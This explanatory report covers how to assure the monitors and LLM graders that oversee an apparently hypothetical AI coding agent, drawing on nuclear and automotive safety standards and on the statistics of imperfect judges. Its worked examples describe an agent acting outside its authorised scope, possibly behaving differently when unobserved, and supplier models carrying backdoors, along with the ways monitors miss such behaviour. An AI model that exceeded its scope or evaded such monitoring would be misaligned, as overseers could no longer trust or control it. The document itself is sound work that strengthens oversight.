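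A reading that is too weak to support a claim can still count against it. The company claims that the agent goes outside its scope in fewer than one session in a thousand. Suppose engineers investigate every alarm from 10,000 sessions and confirm that 40 sessions were out of scope. The true number is at least 40, so the claim is false for that period. Any violations the monitor missed would only increase the total.

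If the engineers confirm only two alarms, the estimated total number of violations depends on the monitor's catch rate. If it catches 90% of violations, the estimate is about two, well within the claim. If it catches 10%, the estimate is about 20, twice as many as the claim allows. Confirmed alarms give the company a minimum number of violations, but it cannot estimate a maximum without knowing how many the monitor misses.

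This asymmetry weakens when false alarms are common. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of out-of-scope sessions but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one session in a thousand is out of scope, 10,000 sessions would produce about 109 alarms, and only nine of them would be real. At twice that rate there would be about 118. The count varies by about ten through chance alone, so the company could easily miss the doubling. A raw alarm count is therefore weak evidence either way until somebody has investigated the alarms.

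Investigating 109 alarms to find nine violations is also tedious, and people who expect false alarms may check each alarm less carefully. In its guidance on control systems, HSE advises plants to track nuisance alarms and to avoid alarms for events that don't deserve an operator's attention. Some events can go into a log instead, provided that somebody reviews it later. The company could log minor departures from scope and keep its alarms for actions that need a quick response.

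### Safety performance indicators

Makers of autonomous vehicles have a formal way to check their safety cases against operating data. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the indicator is violated and the claim is false.

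The definition requires both a safety claim and a threshold. Ride smoothness is a safety indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. A camera's 1% rate of missed objects is not one until someone states how many misses the vehicle can tolerate, given its other sensors and where it drives. For the coding agent, "confirmed out-of-scope sessions per thousand, with a limit of one" would meet both requirements, while "alarms per week" would meet neither.

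An indicator also differs from a monitor that shuts the vehicle down. Koopman and Kane point out that some violations require no action by an individual vehicle and appear only in records from the whole fleet. In their example, a maker allows for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not invalidate the safety case, because it may be the one the maker allowed for. If incidents occur independently and exactly at the permitted rate, a fleet has about a 63% chance of at least one in 100 million kilometres, but only a 2% chance of four or more. A threshold of four incidents would therefore raise far fewer false alarms about the safety case than a threshold of one, but would take longer to reveal a real problem.

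Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that a claim is false if its indicator is violated, but can also be false while the indicator stays within its threshold. The indicator may not catch every way the claim can fail, and a large safety case has too many claims for engineers to attach an indicator to each one. A safety case can therefore contain false claims even when all its indicators are within their thresholds.

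Part of their answer is to use two kinds of indicator. Lagging indicators count harm that has happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators count events that may precede harm, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. UL 4600 does not allow makers to rely on lagging indicators alone. Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check the other indicators. If a serious loss occurs and no lower-level indicator gave any warning, the set of indicators has a gap. For the coding agent, a customer's report of an unauthorised change that raised no alarm would reveal such a gap, even if the monitor's figures looked good. This work is still at an early stage, and they do not claim that their list of checks is complete.

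### Choosing what to monitor from the safety case

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) propose using the safety case to decide what to monitor, whereas companies often monitor whatever their systems already record. In this method, developed at the University of York, engineers go through the argument before deployment and ask what could happen in operation to make each part false. They write down each possible challenge and the counter-evidence that would support it. For each piece of counter-evidence, they then decide what to monitor, how to judge the result and what will trigger a response.

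Their example is an autonomous vehicle with a component that detects pedestrians. Test results are part of the safety case's evidence that the component meets its safety requirement. Engineers would monitor how often the component misses pedestrians across the fleet, and the trigger would be a rate per thousand miles more than 10% above the rate in tests. The component comfortably beat its requirement in tests, so it can exceed the trigger and still meet the requirement, which leaves time to investigate. Other triggers include a camera that hasn't been calibrated for more than six months and an unapproved version of the detection software.

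When a reading reaches a trigger, engineers examine every part of the safety case it could affect. If they find that the vehicle's other sensors make up for the problem, or that they set the trigger badly, they record this as a rebuttal. Otherwise they have to act, perhaps by reducing the vehicles' speed or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

The method gives a reason for each monitor, but Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left evaluating the resulting monitors to future work. Measurement can be hard, as in their main example, where a fleet operator can count a missed pedestrian only if another source, such as a second sensor or an incident report, shows that the pedestrian was there. The recorded rate is therefore a minimum, like the number of confirmed alarms from the coding agent's monitor.

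*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends that the people responsible for each assumption also specify how often the signal updates, what response is required, how soon it must happen and who has the authority to resolve the matter. The survey recommends planning for the monitor's own failures too, including stale information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts.

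The coding-agent company could use the same approach. The thresholds below are invented for illustration.

| Assumption in the safety case | Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command passes through the monitor | Network requests that match no command in the monitor's records | One request | The security lead suspends the agent that day |
| The company has tested the version now running | The version recorded at the start of each session | Any untested version | The system ends the session immediately |
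| The agent's tasks resemble those in the tests | The share of sessions in repositories that the tests did not cover | More than 5% in a week | The product lead limits the agent to tested repositories |
| Fewer than one session in a thousand is out of scope | Out-of-scope sessions that engineers have confirmed | Five in 10,000 sessions | Engineers find the cause within a week and review the claim |

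The last trigger is set at half the permitted rate so that the company can investigate before the claim fails. All four signals can come from unclassified instruments because the company uses them to find reasons for doubt. The company cannot claim more risk reduction from the monitor just because none of the signals is triggered.

### Do strict limits discard useful evidence?

A critic could argue that limits like ONR's ignore evidence. If the company has tested its three monitors together on thousands of dangerous actions and found that they rarely miss the same one, treating them as a single monitor disregards that result and gives the company less reason to pay for the second and third. Too much caution can also distort priorities by drawing money towards risks that exist mainly in the calculation. Nuclear experts recognise the problem. A research report published by ONR recommends that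 plant risk models improve, where possible, on the assumption that a software failure disables every redundant component running that software.

The usual reply is that the limits apply only to credit, so the company can still run all three monitors and use their data. HSE gives owners a reason to maintain even low-integrity instruments, because doing so helps to show that they have reduced risk so far as is reasonably practicable, the legal test in Britain. Underestimating the risk is also more dangerous than overestimating it. If the company plans for one successful dangerous action a year and the true figure is 0.01, it has spent too much on other safeguards. If it plans for 0.01 and the true figure is one, such actions succeed a hundred times as often as it expected, and it may already have removed the safeguards that would have limited the damage.

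This reply justifies a cautious starting point, but not ignoring good evidence about joint failures. The company could test the three monitors as one system. If it tested about 460 dangerous actions and none got past all three, the formula for statistical testing would give 99% confidence that the combined probability of failure is at most 0.01. For 0.001, it would need about 4,600.

Those figures hold only if the mix of test actions matches the mix of dangerous actions the agent will attempt in use. Testers can estimate that mix for a reactor's protection system from a list of the ways the plant can go wrong. Nobody has a comparable list for a coding agent, and its most dangerous action may be one it has never tried. If the company could defend its sample, 460 clean tests would be a good argument for a claim ten times stronger than the combined limit. Otherwise, one in ten would be more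 defensible.

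## Can a monitor that is itself an AI model meet a formal standard?

With today's methods, an AI monitor can meet parts of a formal safety standard, but probably not all of one unless its task is very simple. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote under contract for the nuclear regulator ONR, takes a similar view of AI components in general. It concludes that they cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. The report's advice is about nuclear sites, so it applies to the coding agent's monitor only by analogy. But most of the obstacles it describes come from how developers make AI models and would be the same in a software company.

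### What a two-part case would need from a trained model

ONR asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks, and its consultants expect AI systems to follow the same scheme. Both parts depend on a specification of what the system should do with every input, which nobody can write for a language-model monitor. "Block commands outside the agent's authorised scope" is a goal, but two engineers may disagree about which commands this covers. In practice, the training data fills in the rest of the specification. More effort would not solve this, because engineers who could state the right answer for every input could write an ordinary program and would not need AI.

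In conventional software, a good development process is evidence of quality because each stage finds and removes faults from earlier stages. Training an AI model has no equivalent, because if the model wrongly approves a command, engineers can't trace the error to a design decision, and retraining the model to correct it may change its answers to unrelated commands. AI development methods also change quickly, so a standard that defined good practice could soon be out of date.

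Independent checks are slightly easier. An outside team can use static analysis to show that the code running the model has no run-time errors. This doesn't assess the model's judgement, which the team tests mainly by supplying inputs and looking at the outputs. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values because they can predict what happens between them. AI models sometimes fail far from any obvious boundary, so a monitor that correctly blocks two similar commands may still miss a third. In most applications a person must also decide the right answer to each test or review the model's output, which limits how many tests are practical.

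If the company builds its monitor on a supplier's model, it may not know what data the supplier used. ONR's consultants warn that such models can contain backdoors, accidental or deliberate, that make them misbehave in specific circumstances. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal one unless they happen to reproduce those circumstances.

An AI monitor can meet the requirement for configuration control more fully than any other. The company can record the model version, instructions, thresholds and test data much as it would for any program. Changes are harder to manage. With conventional software, engineers work out which functions a change affects and repeat the relevant tests. But even the order of the training data can affect how a trained model turns out, so ONR's consultants expect almost any change to training to require complete revalidation. A change in the agent's work can also make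 the old tests unrepresentative, even if the monitor stays the same.

### A fixed check and a language-model judge

Suppose the company puts two checks between the agent and its servers. One is a short program that blocks any network request to an address that isn't on an approved list. The other is the language model that reads each command and judges whether it is in scope.

| Requirement | Address check | Language-model judge |
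|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | Yes, the list and one rule | No, only a goal and examples |
| Design that reviewers can trace to the specification | Yes | No, training determines the behaviour |
| Independent analysis | Reviewers can read all the code | Reviewers can analyse the code around the model, but not its judgement |
| Thorough testing | Tests can cover every branch and boundary | Tests can cover only a small sample of possible commands |
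| Configuration control | Yes | Yes, if the supplier keeps the version fixed |
| Retesting after a change | The affected parts | Normally everything |

The address check could plausibly meet a formal standard, and the company has good evidence for it, but it covers little. For example, it would miss a harmful request to an approved address. The language model might catch that request and covers much more, but the evidence for it is weak.

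One way round this is to design the system so that it stays safe whatever the AI component does. ONR's consultants give the example of a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. Limiting the language model's output to "allow" or "block" doesn't provide the same protection, because the model can still allow a dangerous command.

The company could instead run its conventional checks first and use the language model only to block additional actions. A bad answer from the model could then stop some harmless work, but it could not weaken the conventional protection. The safety case would rely only on the conventional checks.

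That arrangement would still not justify using AI because, as ONR's consultants point out, a random number generator with the same limits on its output would be just as safe. The company would have to show that the model provides a benefit that a simpler tool could not, and that its false alarms don't cancel out that benefit.

### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

ONR's consultants divide automated monitors into three kinds, according to whether they watch an AI component's inputs, its internal state or its outputs. The usual aim is for a simpler, more trustworthy system to watch a complex one and step in when something goes wrong. Some AI systems may be so complex that only another AI system can monitor them. The monitor then needs assessing too, although it could be simpler or easier to explain than the system it watches.

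An environment monitor checks that the AI is working in the conditions its developers intended. This is easy if the condition is a temperature range, harder if photographs must have suitable lighting, and harder still if the inputs must resemble the training data. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection, also depend on the training data, so they share many of the problems of the model they monitor. Some also make the model's predictions less accurate. ONR's consultants conclude that monitors "should not be heavily relied upon to detect out-of-distribution errors".

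They suggest narrowing the permitted conditions until a reliable check is possible, or changing the surroundings, for example by installing more lights. The coding-agent company could limit the agent to named repositories and programming languages, and enforce the limit with an ordinary program. That check could support a fairly strong claim in a safety case, but the company would give up some of the ability to deal with new situations that it wanted from AI.

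A health monitor checks the component's internal state, often through a confidence value. Developers can train a model to produce this value, calculate it from the strength of the output signal, or test whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. ONR's consultants warn against reading the value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations, because there is little evidence of how it relates to the chance of being right. For example, if the language-model monitor approves a command with a confidence of 0.99, that doesn't show that one such approval in a hundred is wrong. The value is also not independent, since the model that misjudged the command may have produced it.

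The company could collect many approvals with values near 0.99 and have engineers count the errors. The error rate would then be the evidence, but only for similar commands and the same version of the model. Without that work, the company could still use low values to choose which sessions engineers read first, as long as the safety case did not depend on those values.

A behaviour monitor checks outputs against limits. For example, it may stop a vehicle from crossing a boundary, or act as an interlock that prevents dangerous valve positions. Of the three kinds, this one seems most likely to meet a formal standard, because a conventional program or physical device can often enforce the limit. Choosing the limit is difficult because the system must be both safe and effective. A vehicle that never moves is safe but useless, and one that drives well is still unsafe if it cannot see certain objects.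 When the data are complex, designers may be unable to say where the safe and effective range of operation ends.

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. ONR's consultants describe AI that proposes designs, which conventional software then tests. The AI can fail most of the time and still be useful, provided the tests identify a good design when it appears. This partly applies to the coding agent's proposed changes, since tests and human reviewers examine them before anyone uses them. It does not apply to commands that take effect immediately, because a later check cannot undo the harm.

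Monitoring is hardest for AI that plans long sequences of actions across several systems. If nobody can tell in advance whether a plan is correct, a monitor can only react once the system has entered an unsafe state. An effective plan may also begin with unusual steps that look like a fault and trigger an unnecessary intervention. ONR's consultants therefore recommend developing assurance methods for AI that provides information, gives advice or has limited control before developing them for fully autonomous AI. On that scale, the company's grader provides information and its monitor has limited control, while the agent is closer to full autonomy, so methods for assuring the monitor may be developed before methods for assuring the agent.

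### AI used only for logging or diagnostics

AI may be easier to justify when it plays no part in a safety function, such as when it looks for patterns in recorded data. The developer must still demonstrate that the AI is independent of the safety function. Having no direct connection to the shut-off system is not enough, because people may act on the AI's diagnosis. If an AI summary of a week's logs leaves out a warning, an engineer may postpone an inspection. ONR's consultants therefore say that operators need to know that AI produced the output and how to interpret it. They also note that omissions can be much harder to spot than incorrect statements.

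To show independence, developers must identify everything the AI could do within the system, which is unlikely to be possible for AI with much autonomy. The company's grader is a better candidate because it only reads stored sessions. But if managers use its weekly figures to decide whether to relax the monitor or end a human review, the grader affects safety, and the company would have to assess it for that use. Without that assessment, the company should give the grader read-only access, label its verdicts as AI output and keep them out of decisions about safeguards.

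ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that gives guidance on using AI in safety-related functions, reflects some of these distinctions. According to ONR's consultants, it covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. The language-model monitor belongs in the first group if the company relies on it for protection, and the address check belongs in the second. The report is intended to be consistent with IEC 61508, the general standard behind safety integrity levels.

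ISO/IEC 42001 instead sets out how an organisation should govern its AI work, including risk management and continuous monitoring. A supplier's certificate under this standard would be evidence about the supplier's management, but the company would still need to find out how many dangerous commands the monitor misses.

### What a single session can reveal

A monitor that reads one session at a time cannot verify some claims, however capable it is. One example is the claim that an agent behaves the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is watching, because checking this requires comparing two sessions. Another is the claim that a service did not let one customer's data influence its reply to another. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) calculates the best accuracy a monitor could achieve in such cases.

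Xu calls the record of one execution a trace. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violating traces that the monitor blocks and the share of clean traces that it approves. A monitor scores 50% if it guesses at random or blocks everything.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of clean traces and P₁ the distribution of violating ones. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of traces. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If A is the set of traces that the monitor approves, then

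balanced accuracy = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½TV.

The last step follows because no choice of A can produce a difference greater than TV.

| TV | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Clean and violating sessions look the same |
| 0.5 | 75% | Half of violations leave a sign that never occurs in clean sessions, and the rest look clean |
| 1 | 100% | Every possible session is recognisable as clean or violating |

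The inequality is a standard result in statistics. Xu used it to separate what a monitor cannot detect from what it could detect but misses. In the test sessions, an assistant gave a user a personal detail, such as a delivery address. In violating sessions, the detail came from another customer's data. Xu varied how often the detail was plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as an address, so TV was known exactly.

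Nine language models judged the sessions. At a TV of 0, they all scored about 50%, which is the best possible result. At a TV of 1, a simple program of about 20 lines scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Much of the shortfall came from the instructions. When Xu added a sentence asking whether the detail was the right kind for the request, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a TV of 0, the same sentence made no real difference, as expected mathematically. A safety case should therefore treat a monitor's instructions as part of the monitor, because earlier test results may no longer apply if the instructions are rewritten.

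More evidence also helped. Xu reran the same request with different data for the other customer, then gave the monitors both results and a rule for comparing them. They averaged 90.0%, compared with 50.4% when they had to imagine the second run. To claim that its agent behaves the same way when unobserved, the company will need to run suitable comparisons, because a better model reading the same single session cannot supply the missing information.

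Comparing runs can also produce false alarms, because the wording of a reply can vary for harmless reasons. Monitors instructed to look for any difference flagged 75.7% of clean sessions.

Models that did well on one task did not always do well on another. Xu also tested the method on sycophancy, here meaning a model's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. With two runs and a comparison rule, the average score was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on the data-leak task and about 50% on sycophancy. This supports ONR's expectation that operators show that a device suits each new application.

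The mathematical limit applies to any monitor that reads one trace. The measured scores are less general because Xu's preprint uses mostly synthetic sessions and older models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may do better than 60.9%.

An error in an early version of the test suggests that companies should be careful about using one language model to check another. Two language-model judges, which would have looked like an independent check, approved all 40 of Xu's original test designs. A simple statistical test then found a flaw the judges had missed. The other customer's detail was the larger or later value in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which gave the monitors an unintended clue. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

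### Proposals for grading AI monitors

If an AI monitor can't meet the production requirements of existing standards, one alternative is to grade the evidence that it works. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a four-level scheme for any control that limits harm from an AI system. To reach a level, a control must also meet the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Requirement | What the company might need for its monitor |
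|---|---|---|
| L0, present | The control exists and someone has recorded it | An entry in the system's documentation |
| L1, designed | Reviewers have checked that the AI cannot bypass it and that it fails safely | Evidence that the agent cannot avoid the monitor, and that commands stop if the monitor crashes |
| L2, observed | Its measured effectiveness meets thresholds set in advance | A test with dangerous commands and a maximum miss rate |
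| L3, verified | An independent party has verified the effectiveness evidence | A review by a separate function or an outside organisation |

A separate scale describes who produced the evidence, from the team that built the system (I0) to an external party with no commercial dependence on the result (I3). A control tested only by its own team cannot be rated above L2. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava requires at least L2 before a safety argument can rely on the control, and expects L3.

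The scheme would be easier for a language-model monitor to satisfy than ONR's, because it does not require a traceable development process. That is also its main weakness, since the argument then relies more on tests, which can't cover most possible inputs. How reliable an L2 monitor must be also depends on the threshold. With a maximum miss rate of 10%, a monitor could pass by catching 29 dangerous commands out of 29, while a maximum of 0.1% would require it to catch 2,995 out of 2,995. Both figures assume that the tests are independent and representative. Srivastava requires people to set the threshold from the risk they can tolerate, but two controls at L2 may still differ greatly in reliability.

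Srivastava also proposes testing a control by comparing otherwise identical trials with it switched on and off. In an invented example, failures lead to harm in 12 of 40 trials without the control and 1 of 80 with it. These rates are 30% and 1.25%, which suggest that the control reduces harm by a factor of 24. But the samples are small. Using the highest plausible rate with the control and the lowest plausible rate without it gives a factor of only about 2.4, a tenth of the first estimate.

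Srivastava requires that every limit on an AI system's authority be enforced by a mechanism that does not depend on model output. This rule could prevent the coding-agent company from using its monitor as it intends. On a strict reading, a language model could detect misuse of production passwords, but only something like a conventional access control could count as the limit on using them.

The scheme also tries to avoid repeating every test after every change. People declare how strongly each piece of evidence depends on each component, and the size of a change then determines whether they review the evidence, repeat the test or discard the result. By default, a minor change to a critical component requires a retest and a major one invalidates the evidence. This would save work, but it assumes that people can recognise a minor change. That is doubtful for AI models, because ONR's consultants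 warn that small changes in training can have unpredictable effects. A cautious company could treat every new model version as a major change. The rules are reasonable, but Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework empirically, so there is no evidence yet that they lead to better decisions.

Another proposed rule is that when a claim about deployment needs several kinds of evidence, it can be no stronger than the weakest of them. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue for this rule in *AI Sandboxes*, which examines the controlled environments where developers test AI systems. If the company measured its monitor's catch rate very precisely, but in a test environment that barely resembled its real servers, the poor resemblance would limit the claim, and running thousands more tests in the same environment would not help.

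Casey, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry*, use a structured argument instead of a scale. They build it with Eliminative Argumentation, a method built around defeaters. Their AI system monitors telemetry, the readings that a robotic arm used in human spaceflight sends to a ground station. The argument covers the share of anomalies the system detects, its false alarms, and the risk that operators will become complacent because they rely on it.

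Casey and colleagues are developing the argument alongside the system, so it can influence what they evaluate and build. One of their defeaters is that operators may become desensitised to the AI's reports because too many are false. A test report might list the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, but a more sensitive system may raise both. Overall protection could then get worse even though the AI detects more anomalies.

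The coding-agent company could record the same doubt before it finishes its monitor. Engineers could address it by inserting known test violations into the normal queue of alerts and counting how many their colleagues stop in time. Srivastava's scheme would require a similar measurement, since it gives credit for human oversight only after tests with planted errors and a realistic workload.

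## When does an automated evaluator's verdict count as evidence?

An automated evaluator's verdict can count as evidence if its mistakes would do no harm, if something else would catch them, or if its users know how often it is wrong on cases like theirs. Carmakers address the first two conditions through tool qualification, which means showing that they can trust a tool for the way they use it to build or check a system. The third requires measurement and some arithmetic. The coding-agent company's grader, the language model that marks finished sessions as inside or outside the agent's authorised scope, has trouble meeting any of the three.

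### Tool qualification in the car industry

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to evaluate every software tool they use, including version control systems and small helper programs. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch describe how they did this for a car-parts supplier. They list the tools and then the uses of each tool, because a failure harmless in one use may be dangerous in another.

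Each use of the tool gets two ratings, which together give a tool confidence level (TCL). The first, tool impact, is TI2 if a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or leave one undetected, and TI1 otherwise. The second, tool error detection, is TD1 if the developers are highly confident that they would prevent or notice a wrong output, TD2 if they are moderately confident, and TD3 if their confidence is low or unknown.

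| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Suppose developers use a compression program to package their software for release. It could corrupt a file, so its impact is TI2. But if they unpack the archive and compare every file with the original, they will almost certainly notice any corruption, which justifies TD1 and therefore TCL1. Nobody has examined the compression program itself, and the developers now depend on the comparison program instead.

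The name "confidence level" is misleading. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) explains that it refers to the confidence a use requires, not the confidence a tool has earned. TCL1 means that the tool's errors are harmless or that the developers would catch them elsewhere, so a very bad tool can be at TCL1 if somebody checks everything it produces. Vendors nevertheless advertise tools with phrases like "TCL1 can be reached", which Bagnara expects expert witnesses to discredit if a case goes to court. He is chief technology officer of a company that makes such tools, so he is criticising his own industry's marketing.

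Only TCL2 and TCL3 require qualification. The standard offers four methods, and its preference among them depends on the automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. For a TCL3 tool at levels C and D, it highly recommends two of them:

- validating the tool by testing
- using a tool that its makers developed to a safety standard.

It gives a weaker recommendation to relying on a record of past use or evaluating the tool's development process. Validation has to be done in the user's own environment, with the exact production configuration. Bagnara says this requires thousands of tests for a program that checks source code against coding rules, and tens of thousands for a compiler, which translates source code into machine code.

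The amount of evidence people must provide about a tool can depend on how much they rely on it. Engineers who check a compiler's output by hand need less evidence about the compiler, while those who use a code checker to justify dropping some of their tests need more evidence about the checker.

Other industries follow similar reasoning. Under DO-330, the tool standard for airborne software, the required qualification level depends on how the tool could affect the software's development and how critical that software is. ONR, the nuclear regulator, considers a tool's impact and the likelihood that other tools or processes would detect the faults it introduces, much as ISO 26262 does. For ONR, qualification covers only one version of a tool, and any revision calls for an analysis of what has changed and how much requalification that requires. After a compiler update, developers must retest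 all the software they regenerate with it, unless they can show that the machine code is the same.

### The grader with and without human review

ISO 26262 does not apply to a software company's grader, but the company can borrow its steps. The grader only reads stored sessions, so it cannot introduce a fault, but it can miss one by marking an out-of-scope session as clean. Its tool impact is therefore TI2 once the safety case uses its figures.

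Wildmoser and colleagues identify possible failures by combining each output of a tool with prompts such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong". Applying this method to the grader's weekly list of verdicts produces four failures: the grader may skip sessions, count a session twice, flag a clean session or pass a violating one. An ordinary program can catch the first two by comparing the list with the log store. Engineers will catch the third if they investigate every flag. The fourth is the most dangerous and the hardest to catch, because nothing draws attention to a session the grader passed.

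| How the company uses the grader | Impact | Detection of missed violations | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody bases a decision or a claim on its verdicts | TI1 | Irrelevant | TCL1 |
| Its figures go straight into the safety case | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Engineers investigate every flagged session | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Engineers also read a random sample of the unflagged sessions | TI2 | TD2 at best | TCL2 at best |
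| Engineers judge every session themselves before they see the verdict | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |

These ratings are illustrative. A company could most easily fool itself with the arrangement in the third row, because it can truthfully say that a human reviews the grader's findings, even though that review doesn't catch violations the grader missed. The arrangement in the fourth row is better, but it requires a large sample. If engineers read 100 random unflagged sessions and find no violations, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of unflagged sessions contain one. Getting that figure below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sessions, again with no violations found. In the last row, the grader is safe to use but almost redundant.

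Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites research showing that both experts and novices rely too much on automated advice, and that training alone does not prevent this. It also cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. The reviewers in the last row therefore reach their own judgement first.

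At TCL3 the company would have to qualify the grader. A record of past use provides little evidence if nobody would have noticed the grader's misses. A language model's development process also provides weak evidence, for the same reasons as with the monitor, and the supplier is unlikely to have built the model to a safety standard. The remaining method is validation, in which engineers give the grader sessions whose correct verdicts they already know and count its errors.

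### Correcting an imperfect grader's figures

Validation measures the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of out-of-scope sessions it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of clean sessions it leaves unflagged. With both, the company can estimate the true rate of violations from the rate of flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

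Flags come from violations that the grader catches and from clean sessions that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader flags 1.2% of sessions, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995. The true violation rate is then 0.007 / 0.795, or about 0.88%. In 10,000 sessions, the grader would raise 120 flags, about 70 for real violations and 50 false alarms. It would also miss about 18 violations. The 1.2% flag rate is higher than the true rate because the false alarms outnumber the misses.

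If the specificity is instead 0.985, the formula gives −0.003 / 0.785, or about −0.4%, which is impossible as a rate. A grader with that specificity would flag about 1.5% of sessions even if every one were clean, so false alarms alone could explain the 1.2%, and we can't distinguish the true rate from zero. A drop of one percentage point in specificity is therefore enough to remove what had been clear evidence of violations.

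The company can only estimate the two error rates, so Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the graded sessions and the human-labelled ones. Suppose engineers labelled 1,000 clean sessions, of which the grader wrongly flagged five, and 100 violating sessions, of which it caught 80. If the grader then flagged 120 of 10,000 sessions, the 95% interval for the violation rate would run from about 0.13% to 1.5%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so the company should label more clean sessions next. Grading another 10,000 sessions would help much less. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first and using its error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between clean and violating sessions.

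If the company used a grader with a specificity of 0.995 to test its claim that fewer than one session in a thousand is out of scope, the grader would flag about 0.58% of sessions at a true rate of exactly 0.1%, and 0.50% if there were no violations. To tell these apart reliably, the company would need to know the specificity to within about 0.08 percentage points, which would take roughly 31,000 labelled clean sessions. Testing the claim directly would take far less work, since finding no violations in about 3,000 randomly chosen sessions would support it at 95% confidence.

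It takes less work to have engineers investigate every flag and, as with the monitor's confirmed alarms, divide the rate of confirmed violations by the sensitivity. In the first example this is 0.70% / 0.80, which is again 0.88%, and specificity no longer matters. The company would still have to measure sensitivity, which is difficult when real violations are rare, so engineers would probably have to stage some.

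### Error rates measured elsewhere

Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works if violations are more or less common among the graded sessions than among the labelled ones, so a company can deliberately include many violations in its labelled set. But the result assumes that the grader's chance of error depends only on whether a session really contains a violation. If subtle violations are harder to spot than blatant ones, a sensitivity measured on blatant ones will be too high for an agent whose violations are mostly subtle.

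Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how much this matters. He had two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, and two other models judge whether the answers were correct. He summarised each judge by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

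| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Within one subject, the same judge could be moderately good on one model's answers and nearly useless on another's. For Mistral Large on Gemma 3's biology answers, the confidence interval for J included zero. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies every error in the numerator. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, a biology comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. In a simulation with a poor judge whose J differed by 0.3 between the two models, correcting with shared error rates gave results further from the truth than the uncorrected figures.

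The company could make the same mistake when it updates its agent. Suppose the old agent's true rate is 0.88%, as before. The new agent violates its scope in 1.5% of sessions, but more subtly, so the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and it flags about 1.1% of sessions. If the company corrects that figure using the old sensitivity, it gets about 0.75%, and the new agent looks safer even though it violates its scope more often. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. He adds that finding no clear difference in J is necessary for sharing but does not prove that sharing is safe.

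An alternative correction, PPI++, starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts. It was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen formula in Fiedler's simulations, partly because it uses fresh labels for each model. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because methods like PPI++ can become biased when the labelled cases are not representative of the cases in use. To use PPI++, the company would need to label a representative sample, which would contain hardly any violations. Using Rogan–Gladen with new staged violations for each version of the agent seems more practical, as long as the staged violations resemble the real ones.

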